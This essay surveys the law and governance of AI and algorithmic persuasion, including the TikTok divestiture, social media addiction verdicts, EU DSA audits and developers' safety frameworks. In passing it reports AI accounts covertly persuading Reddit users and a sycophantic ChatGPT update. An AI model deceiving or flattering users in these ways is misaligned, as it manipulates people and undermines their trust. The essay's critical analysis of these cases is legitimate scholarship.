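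The forum's moderators objected that nobody had asked them or the users. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The company banned the accounts and made formal legal demands. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* raises the question of why Reddit, if it could detect the accounts, waited for volunteers to complain.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future studies. The researchers decided not to publish their results. They admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. People need to know how well covert AI persuasion works, but secretly using someone else's forum wasn't the only way to study it. Velez and colleagues later did so with recruited voters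 on their own chatbot service.

Assigning blame is the easiest part of this case. Establishing liability is harder, because a user who awarded a delta to an imaginary counsellor would struggle to show a loss that a court could compensate. The university judged the risks minimal, which may be right about outcomes but doesn't address the deception. The users also had a strong claim to an explanation, which the researchers could not easily give while anonymous. A binding decision by the ethics committee would have taken very little effort and come before the first comment was posted.

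### Two British answers

In its November report on advertising, the ICO concluded that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an AI agent run or optimise a campaign. Language models and agents don't create new data protection requirements, but organisations have to show that they understand and oversee the systems they "build, buy or use". They also need evidence from their suppliers about data sources, purposes and controls, and a label or contractual promise isn't enough by itself.

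Because this attaches the duty to a role, the lender and the agency could not escape it by saying that nobody had read the advert. Using someone's searches to infer that he has lost his job also counts as processing personal information, so the companies would have to justify the inference. But the ICO was applying data protection law, which mainly governs how organisations use information about people. If the software had shown the same false deadline to everyone, without using personal data, the man would have to rely on other laws, such as those on misleading advertising.

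The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have less power and money than the developers, and are not in the best position to spot risks. The committee wants the duty to prevent harm to fall on whoever is best able to prevent it.

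In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee calls for due-diligence duties for everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI, so developers would not be responsible for everything. The duties would depend on each party's role and how serious the risk is. The committee also calls for a single regulator with the power to impose sanctions.

Graded duties suit the loan case well. The developer can reduce invented deadlines for all its customers at once, but only the network can see that the adverts are going to people out of work. However, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the committee gives shopping as an example of a low-risk use, so many commercial influence systems could face only light requirements. Enforcement is another problem. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science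 and Trade Committee listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also pointed out that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A claimant who cannot pursue the developer can pursue only the company that used its model.

The government missed its 14 November deadline for replying to the human rights committee. It had still not replied when campaigners complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December. In September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), had told the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", a statement that did not commit it to any of them.

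### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

American courts have gone further. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who had used YouTube from the age of 6 and Instagram from 11. She said compulsive use contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first in which a jury treated social media apps as defective products.

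Section 230, a US law, usually protects companies from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore challenged the platforms' design instead of the posts, citing features such as endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, constant notifications and beauty filters. They argued that the companies had negligently built addictive products and failed to warn people about them.

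The same approach answers the claim that nobody chose the message. No one at Instagram decided what K.G.M. would see on a particular evening, but people at the company decided that the feed would never end. The jury also saw internal documents about attracting and keeping young users. One memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. The company therefore knew that children below its age limit were using the app, and a company without such documents might do better in court.

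The companies pointed to medical records indicating abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor in K.G.M.'s problems. But the jury had to decide only whether the apps were a "substantial factor", not whether they were the only cause. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment, and assigned 70 percent of the total to Meta. Meta's share, $4.2 million, equals about nine minutes of its revenue at its third-quarter rate. The judge refused a new trial in early June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A higher court could still overturn the verdict.

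The other pending cases matter much more to the companies than this award. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial*, counts more than 3,000 in the California proceeding and a similar number in a federal one. At $6 million each, 6,000 cases would come to $36 billion. K.G.M.'s case was a "bellwether", a test case meant to show both sides what the rest are worth, but most of the later bellwethers have settled. In early November, Snap became the last of four companies to settle with two more teenagers, on confidential terms. Settlements involve no admission of liability and set no precedent, and they don't show what other juries would do.

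Settlements can change products. In August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists some of the terms for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta also has to offer a feed that isn't personalised. Some observers objected that several terms would be unconstitutional if a law imposed them.

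About $5 billion of the money depends on whether the states persuade Meta's competitors to accept similar terms. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose particular rules on its rivals. TikTok then agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. Officials who should be choosing the best rules for the public now have a financial reason to prefer the ones Meta and TikTok negotiated.

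### Proving cause after the harm

K.G.M. won her case 14 years after she started using YouTube. A payment can compensate for some of what happened in that time, and the threat of one may make other companies more careful, but neither helps someone who is being harmed today.

Proof is the other difficulty. Suppose that 10,000 people who have recently lost their jobs see the loan advert. With honest wording, 200 of them would have borrowed, and with the false deadline, 300 do. The share of borrowers who borrowed because of the deadline is:

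1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 200/300 = 1/3

Here p₀ is the rate of borrowing with the honest advert and p₁ is the rate with the false one. (This assumes the deadline didn't put anyone off.) In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the statistics help a claimant only if the message more than doubles the rate. On these figures alone, each of the 300 borrowers has only a one-in-three chance of being a victim, so all of them would lose, although the false advert caused 100 of them to borrow. If 500 had borrowed, the chance would be 60 percent and all 500 could win, including the 200 who would have borrowed anyway.

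Personal evidence can make up for this. The man might have texted a friend that he had to apply before midnight. But someone influenced by a feed or a chatbot over several months is unlikely to have anything so clear. If a chatbot raised support for a referendum proposal from 50 to 51 percent, it would have won over only one Yes voter in 51. None of the voters it won over could prove it or point to a financial loss, even if the result changed.

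A state suing on behalf of its whole population avoids part of this problem, because it could show that the advert produced about 100 extra loans without identifying the borrowers. Laws against misleading the public also help, because a claim under them depends largely on what the company told people. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. But to count the extra loans, a state needs to know how many people would have borrowed anyway, and usually only the companies can measure that.

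Liability can discourage companies from studying the effects of their messages. If a lawyer can use internal research to show that a company knew about a problem, managers may prefer not to commission any. A pharmacy that never measured its customers' anxiety would look better in court than one that measured it and did nothing. A court can reduce this advantage by asking what the company should have known. Legislators could also reverse the burden of proof for companies that keep no comparison figures. A lender without them would then have to show that its false deadline had not caused a customer to borrow.

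## Control by companies and by governments

A court can award compensation only after the harm. Whoever controlled the software behind the loan advert could have changed it before the man borrowed anything. But control means being able to set a system's objective, choose its data, change it and stop it, and the system's owner doesn't always have all four powers.

Suppose a local newspaper owns its app but rents the ranking software from a supplier. The supplier has chosen reading time as the objective and releases a new version every week, and a third firm provides the data about readers. If the software starts to favour alarming health stories, the editor can complain to the supplier, put up with it or take the app offline within a minute.

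A government that distrusts the owner of an influence system can force a sale, but the buyer may gain the same editorial control. The United States has tried forcing a sale with TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance created and which has a reported 82 million daily users in the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China’s Digital Platforms* (2026).

### The divestiture law and the Supreme Court

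The House of Representatives backed the TikTok law by 352 votes to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18. The law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025, with fines of up to $5,000 per user. ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture" if the President was satisfied that no foreign adversary would still control the app and that the American business would have no "operational relationship" with ByteDance. A foreign stake of 20 percent or more counted as control, and an operational relationship included cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

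The government gave two reasons for the law. The first was that China could collect data on Americans. Government lawyers said TikTok staff had sent sensitive data to China through an internal system called Lark, and that one of its search tools could gather information on users' views on subjects such as abortion and gun control (reported in Fortune, 2024). The second was that China could secretly alter what Americans saw.

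Only the second reason is about persuasion, and in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld the law without relying on it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech applied. Because the worry about data was unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok, they used a fairly lenient test, which requires that a law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. They found that the law passed and that Congress would have enacted it because of the data concern alone, so they didn't have to decide whether fear of a manipulated feed was a legitimate reason.

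A lower court had accepted both reasons, writing that the government "acted solely to protect that freedom from a foreign adversary nation" (Fortune, 2024). Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the Supreme Court's result, was glad that his colleagues had not gone so far. He wrote that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'", since journalists and publishers also choose stories without explaining why.

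TikTok users had argued that a ban on cooperating with ByteDance over an algorithm couldn't really be about data. The Supreme Court replied that ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm in China. That answer is weaker if the data stays in the United States. The main remaining worry would then be that ByteDance could steer the feed, a concern the justices didn't rule on.

### What changed hands

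The sale took another year. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, but President Trump extended the deadline five times and told the Attorney General not to enforce the ban. In a letter to Apple, the Department of Justice said it was "irrevocably relinquishing" claims the government might have had against the company for carrying TikTok. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, called the legal theory behind such letters radical because it would let a president nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient.

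In January 2026, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over much of TikTok's American business. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati-backed firm MGX are its managing investors and hold 15 percent each. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit, and other investors share the rest. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* gives the main terms. According to the Congressional Research Service, the joint venture licenses a copy of the algorithm, but ByteDance still owns the intellectual property.

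| Power | Joint venture | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Decides moderation policy; its say over what the feed maximises is not public | Designed the original ranker; its US subsidiaries run advertising, marketing and e-commerce |
| Choosing the data | Keeps US user data in Oracle's American cloud | May not access that data directly, according to the joint venture |
| Changing the system | Retrains, tests and updates the algorithm; reviews the code | Its role in future updates is not public |
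| Stopping the system | Can presumably shut down the US service | Might be able to withdraw the licence, depending on its unpublished terms |

The deal therefore settled who owns most of the company, who decides which videos break the rules, and where the data is stored. It left open who sets the algorithm's objective, which matters most for influence. TikTok also has two systems that influence users, one that ranks the feed and one that delivers ads. The Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* points out that ByteDance's subsidiaries still manage the advertising business, and says the announcement gives outsiders too little information to judge whether the arrangement for the algorithm is legal.

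The US government could still stop TikTok by enforcing the law, though it had already chosen not to for a year. China also had a say. In 2020 it placed export controls on the kind of algorithm TikTok uses, and when Trump announced the deal, he thanked President Xi for approving it. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, thought the result looked a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. American officials had rejected ByteDance's proposals in 2022 because they didn't reduce the security risks enough.

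### What retraining can fix

The joint venture's main protection against a manipulated feed is to retrain the algorithm on American data. Retraining replaces the numbers that the ranking model has learned, so it could remove a slant picked up from old data, at least if the company starts from scratch. But it doesn't change the code that determines what the model predicts and how those predictions are used to order videos.

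Suppose, hypothetically, that one line of code multiplied the score of every video about Taiwan by 0.9. A video that would have scored 50 would score 45 and rank below one that scored 47. Retraining the model would not remove that line, however often the joint venture did it. Retraining also doesn't change the objective. If the code rewards watching time, a model trained on American data learns what keeps Americans watching.

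Somebody therefore has to read the code as well. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who wants TikTok to stay online, described the difficulties in a letter to the joint venture in May. TikTok's algorithms have an estimated two billion lines of code. Oracle once estimated that a review would take three years, or about 1.8 million lines a day, and programmers keep changing the code. A Justice Department official had also concluded that a review couldn't show whether features would serve harmless commercial ends. For example, a line that demotes "low-interest foreign news" might demote videos about Taiwan but also have an ordinary business reason.

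Markey also warns that ByteDance could hide a harmful change inside an urgent security update. The joint venture would then have to install the update before anyone had studied it, or leave its users exposed during the review. The danger depends on whether ByteDance still supplies updates. In his letter, he asks whether it does, whether retraining covers the whole recommender or only parts of it, and what data flows back to ByteDance.

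Reviewers could learn more by testing the feed than by reading all the code. They could create matched accounts, or show the ranker pairs of videos that differ only in their political message, and measure the difference in reach. These tests would catch the 0.9 multiplier without anyone having to find it in the code. They would miss topics nobody thought to test, and outsiders would need the joint venture's help to run them well.

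### The 19.9 percent stake

A 2022 law bans TikTok from federal devices, along with any successor that ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance" develops or provides. In July 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, addressed the narrower question of whether a company counts as "owned" by ByteDance if ByteDance owns 19.9 percent of it (*Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act*, 2026).

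The office concluded that "owned" means a controlling stake. It argued that people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta because he controls it, and that nobody would call an ordinary shareholder the owner. The 2024 law sets the limit at 20 percent. Both laws were meant to keep data from China, and a minority shareholder can't hand over data by itself. The office also considered whether Congress wanted a stricter rule for government phones, since the 2022 law has no exception for a divestiture. It accepted that comparing the two laws could support either view.

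In August, Vought (2026) told federal agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that their staff could use TikTok on government devices. In *bytedance*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick, Bode and Gellis mock the new meaning of "owned" and note that users never had to switch to a new app.

The opinion's reading of "owned" is defensible, but its factual part is weaker because it rests on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel. The Office of Legal Counsel admits that different facts could call its interpretation into question. It also reasons that ByteDance didn't "develop" the current app, since the joint venture is retraining the algorithm, but retraining a model doesn't rewrite the rest of the app's code. The opinion starts from the President's approval of the sale, so it doesn't show that the sale satisfied the ban on operational relationships.

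Two investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former employee dispute that approval in a lawsuit (*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, 2026). They allege that the businesses still share AI models, software and staff. They say ByteDance employees, including some in China, help write searches of American user data and receive aggregated results. They also say the two companies jointly approved a feature that tracks users' precise location, and that app stores still list a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app.

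Anyone can check who publishes the app, but most of the other claims depend on a witness nobody has yet cross-examined. All three petitioners also say they lost money because of the deal. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the petitioners filed too late and have no standing to sue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, judges referred that request in July to the panel that will hear the whole case, and the case was still open in November.

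Politico reported in October that ties between the two businesses continued. Its owner, Axel Springer, has an interest in the subject. The company's head, Mathias Döpfner, had proposed a similar buyout of TikTok's European arm and offered to take part, according to InternetUA's *Власник Politico запропонував викупити європейський підрозділ TikTok у китайської ByteDance* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story. ByteDance called the idea a complete fabrication. Döpfner's plan makes independent confirmation of Politico's report more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss his journalists' work.

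Shared staff and software wouldn't prove that anyone in Beijing is steering the feed. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that is hawkish on China, warned after the deal that Beijing still had the ability to influence the app's content. Even if ByteDance has never slanted the feed, the joint venture can't prove that to users, because they can't see how the feed works.

### The case for leaving control with companies

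One argument for company control is that the people who built a system understand it best, and TikTok's history supports this. TikTok told a court in 2024 that new engineers would need years to learn its code well enough to maintain it. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years also suggests that outsiders would need years to understand the system. Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI restored the older version of GPT-4o in about a day, faster than any legislature could have acted.

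Editorial freedom is also an argument against government control of feeds. People disagree about how much local news, comedy or politics a feed should show, and a user who dislikes one company's mix can try another's. Users would lose that choice if a ministry set the mix for every feed, and the ministry might be deciding how much news about itself people see. A state can also fine or imprison its critics. Benn and Lazar oppose a government takeover for much the same reason.

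The main objection to company control is that companies profit from the influence they are supposed to restrain. When OpenAI released the flattering update, it put good user ratings ahead of its testers' doubts. A firm that earns money from attention will face that choice repeatedly, even if nobody there intends harm. Competition can make it harder to choose well, because a company that holds back may lose users to one that doesn't.

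Company control also concentrates power, which is Benn and Lazar's main complaint, and users can't easily take their friends and followers to another platform. Private owners can also have close ties to the government. The petitioners in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* say that the founder of one investor in the joint venture gave $16 million to a fund supporting Trump, and that MGX used the Trump family's cryptocurrency for a $2 billion investment. A company that needs a president's approval has good reason to avoid annoying him, though these payments don't prove there was a deal.

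### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI developers have published frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks treat persuasion in three different ways.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models for persuasion as low, medium, high or critical, and the company promised not to release a model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place. A high score meant, roughly, that a model could be as persuasive as someone able to shift opinion across a whole country. OpenAI removed the category in the April 2025 version and said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

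The new version keeps formal tracking for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to undo. Persuasion meets these criteria poorly, since most of its measured effects are small and fade. But dropping persuasion also removed a limit on releases just before that limit might have started to matter. The AI models that beat champion debaters in 2026 might not have scored "high", but the old rules would have required OpenAI to check whether its own models did before releasing them.

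OpenAI published the revised framework nine days before it began releasing the flattering update. The old category probably wouldn't have stopped that update, because it covered a model's ability to change people's minds, not its tendency to agree with them. Still, OpenAI removed the category in the same month that its main product had a problem with how it influenced users.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm on a large scale. The framework calls for stronger safeguards if a model reaches this threshold.

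The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said this ability was not yet understood well enough for the company to make commitments about it. Anthropic relies more on its usage policy, which forbids influence operations and the targeting of voters, and on the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which tells them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. These rules allow open persuasion, and Claude asked for donations very effectively when researchers told it to.

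All these approaches use thresholds that measure what a model can do, but the harm from an influence system also depends heavily on its objective and on who receives its messages. A test of persuasive ability would not flag the bandit algorithm that sends urgent adverts to anxious customers, because the algorithm can't write a sentence. The companies also write their own frameworks and can change them, as OpenAI did.

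The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

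Companies that sign the code have to test their models for each risk, define in advance how much risk is acceptable, reduce anything above that level, and report to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for Europe even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. But each signatory proposes its own acceptable level of risk, and the code covers general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary feed ranker. Meta, which earns most of its money from feeds, declined to sign.

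### The case for state control

Elected governments have a stronger claim than any company to control these systems, because voters choose legislators and can remove them but have no such power over Zuckerberg or ByteDance. Governments can also force companies to obey. According to the US government, ByteDance had declined to stop sending American data to China. It gave up most of its American business only under a law that threatened a ban.

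A mandate to pass a law doesn't cover everything officials do with it, though. Congress voted for a sale that would end TikTok's operational relationship with ByteDance by a fixed date. The President moved the date, decided what counted as compliance and, by his own account, helped to bring about the deal. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, the Attorney General represents the government under the agreement and protects the executive branch's exclusive authority to enforce the law. If the executive branch chooses not to enforce the law, Congress has few ways to respond.

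This makes partisan capture a real danger. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* alleges that the White House turned away a group offering $20 billion in favour of investors who paid $14 billion and had helped the President. No court has yet tested that allegation, but even if it is false, the law would have allowed a president to approve a buyer for political reasons if the paperwork appeared to be in order. That buyer would gain influence over what more than 80 million people watch. Legislators could reduce the danger by giving the decision to an independent agency, requiring published reasons and letting rival bidders appeal.

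In China, the state takes a direct part in all four powers. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, include some protections that a Western consumer group would welcome. Companies must explain the basic principles of their recommendations, offer an option that doesn't rely on personal characteristics or let people switch recommendations off, and allow users to delete the labels the software has given them. They may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, or use algorithms to charge people unfairly different prices. Services that can shape public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch.

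The same rules require companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", and to give approved material a prominent place on home pages and in lists of popular searches. In practice, the Communist Party has a large say in what is mainstream. A Chinese video app must therefore serve both the company's objective and the state's. Users who switch off personalisation still see material promoted to serve the state's objective, and some promoted to serve the company's.

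China's government has other means of control too. The Congressional Research Service lists censorship rules, Party committees that take part in company decisions, and security laws that compel firms to help the state. A firm backed by the internet regulator holds 1 percent of the ByteDance company that owns TikTok's core technology, and has a seat on its board. In Washington, the argument over TikTok has centered on whether ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake in the American joint venture is too much. The head of TikTok's global business, which ByteDance owns, also sits on the venture's seven-member board. The Chinese example suggests that the size of a stake is a poor guide to control, and that a regulator should look at who appoints directors, who can change the code and who can refuse an order.

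The consumer protections can be separated from the propaganda duties. A democracy could copy the right to switch off personalisation without telling companies what to promote. The ban on addictive algorithms would be harder to copy safely, because an official with the power to decide which feeds are too absorbing could use it against feeds that criticise the government.

### When a feed counts as speech

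In the United States, the First Amendment limits how far a state can control online platforms. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Texas had forbidden the largest platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had restricted them from banning political candidates. Both states said they were protecting conservatives from biased companies.

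The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds such as Facebook's. A company that selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards is engaged in expression, much like a newspaper editor. A state may not interfere just to produce a balance of views it prefers. This strongly protects company control, even when a company's judgement is bad.

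The majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion. If a company sets its software to demote posts that support a particular cause, the software carries out a human choice, but it is less clear that anyone is expressing anything when the software just shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

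The news app that learned to favour alarming health stories is close to this second kind. Nobody at the company had a view about health news. If such a ranking isn't speech, a legislature could regulate it almost as freely as it regulates car brakes. Oddly, though, an owner who deliberately filled a feed with alarming stories to frighten voters would then have more constitutional protection than one who let it happen by accident.

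Most feeds combine automatic responses to user behavior with editorial rules. TikTok's ranker responds to each tap and pause, but the company also removes videos that break its rules and promotes or demotes others for business reasons, as the Supreme Court noted in the divestiture case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in that case that TikTok's compiling and curating is plainly expressive, while the majority assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. A company could probably strengthen its claim to First Amendment protection by adding a few editorial rules to a feed otherwise based on clicks.

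Later rulings have left the question open. In August 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. Drawing on *Moody*, the court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech and therefore held that Section 230 didn't protect it. The companies' best argument against regulation can thus expose them to lawsuits, because a company that has defended its feed as an editorial product will struggle to claim that the same feed is a neutral conduit when a parent sues.

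In September 2025, another appeals court refused to block the central part of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. The judges in *NetChoice v. Bonta* reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, so they couldn't decide the question for every app at once. That approach is sensible, but it requires evidence about the objective and rules of each feed's ranking system, and the companies hold that evidence.

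Chatbots raise the question in another form because they write the words themselves. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if such output is not the company's speech, people have a right to receive information. A government that could freely decide what a chatbot may say about an election would have the power that the Supreme Court denied Texas in *Moody*.

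## Regulation by prohibition, audit and supervision

Legislators can regulate a company's feed without having officials run it. In the case of the news app that learned to show anxious readers more alarming health stories, they could ban apps from ranking stories by expected reading time. They could instead require the company to look for harms of this kind, reduce them and let an auditor check its work. Or they could place supervisors inside the company, with access to its staff, data and experiments.

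| Method | What it catches best | How fast it works | How a company can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Practices that lawmakers can describe in advance | At once for companies that obey; years if a regulator has to prove a breach | Switch to a close substitute, or leave the market |
| Risk assessment under audit | Harms that nobody listed in advance, if the company looks for them | About once a year | Define the risk vaguely and measure something flattering |
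| Resident supervision | Problems that show up in internal data or staff discussions | Days or weeks, if the supervisors can make the company act | Withhold or redact information, or win the supervisors over |

### What large platforms have to assess

*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), known as the Digital Services Act (DSA), is the EU's main law on online platforms. It puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law doesn't define a systemic risk, but it lists four kinds: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections and public security; and harm to public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being. Companies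 must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

This approach suits software that learns, because lawmakers don't have to guess what it will learn. If the pharmacy's app had 45 million users, the company would have to check who was getting its urgent message, even though no law mentions urgent messages. But the company writes the assessment itself, so it decides how closely to look and what counts as success.

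According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok accepted in its 2025 assessment that watching many similar videos can harm people even when each video follows the company's rules. But it rated that risk only as part of a broad category that also included extended use and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the category's risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, and a reader can't tell how much of either rating reflects repetitive feeds.

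TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software designed to avoid showing a run of similar videos. The assessment doesn't specify how long a run the software allows. To support the medium rating, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules. Isola points out that the removals therefore can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same sad theme.

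Isola also compared three years of assessments by TikTok, Facebook and Instagram in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*. Meta did not separately analyse how engagement-driven design on Facebook and Instagram affects well-being, on the grounds that health effects are relevant to every risk. TikTok had no category for excessive use in 2023 and added one in 2024, a few months after the European Commission began investigating it. The timing suggests that TikTok responded more to the investigation than to the annual assessment. Isola finds that compliance often looks "largely symbolic" because the features that create the risk also bring in the advertising money.

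### Who checks the assessments

Every year, an outside auditor must check whether the company has met its duties. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company to give auditors all the data they need, including personal data, and access to its systems, test environments and offices. Auditors choose their samples without interference, but must consider personalisation and groups such as children when choosing them. Their conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

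The weak point is the standard that auditors apply, which they base on the company's own controls and benchmarks. If a company's benchmark for a repetitive feed is the number of videos removed, an auditor could find that the company met it and merely remark that the benchmark is poor. Auditors also don't have to test the algorithm itself under the general rules unless they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary.

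The company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that hopes to be rehired next year therefore has a reason to be lenient, even though the DSA forbids fees that depend on the result and bars an auditor from serving the same company for more than ten years in a row. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

Independent researchers are a useful check because they choose their own questions and the company doesn't pay them. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways they can get data under Article 40 of the DSA. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or test whether its safeguards work. Others, including people at non-profit groups, can collect the service's publicly accessible data. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group,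 is using the vetted route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

A legal right to access matters because companies have often withdrawn access they gave voluntarily. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, lists several cases. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political adverts. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. Belli helped to found Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and later worked on the EU's access rules.

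Under Article 40, a researcher could ask TikTok for the results of experiments it has already run, but couldn't change what people see. To repeat the experiment that Gauthier and colleagues ran on X, a researcher would still need a setting that users could switch themselves.

Chatbots will test the system further. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that the heavier duties would apply to ChatGPT by January 2027. It classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine because its search function had 159.1 million EU users. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to have to assess its advertising system and publish a database of its ads. They are less sure whether the duties cover conversations that involve no web search, although they argue that the chat function could count as a related system. Those conversations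 are also the hardest for outsiders to study. Anyone can collect the public posts that a feed recommends, but only the user and the company can see a chat. Belli notes that researchers may therefore have to ask people to donate their chats.

### The EU's case against TikTok

The Commission's investigation of TikTok is the best test so far of whether officials can use risk duties to change a ranking system. The Commission has issued findings in stages.

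| Date | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2024 | Opened formal proceedings |
| October 2025 | Issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to public data |
| December 2025 | Closed the part about advertising transparency after TikTok made binding commitments |
| 6 February 2026 | Issued preliminary findings on addictive design |
| July 2026 | Issued preliminary findings on the protection of minors |
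| 6 November 2026 | Issued preliminary findings on the "rabbit hole" effect of the For You feed |

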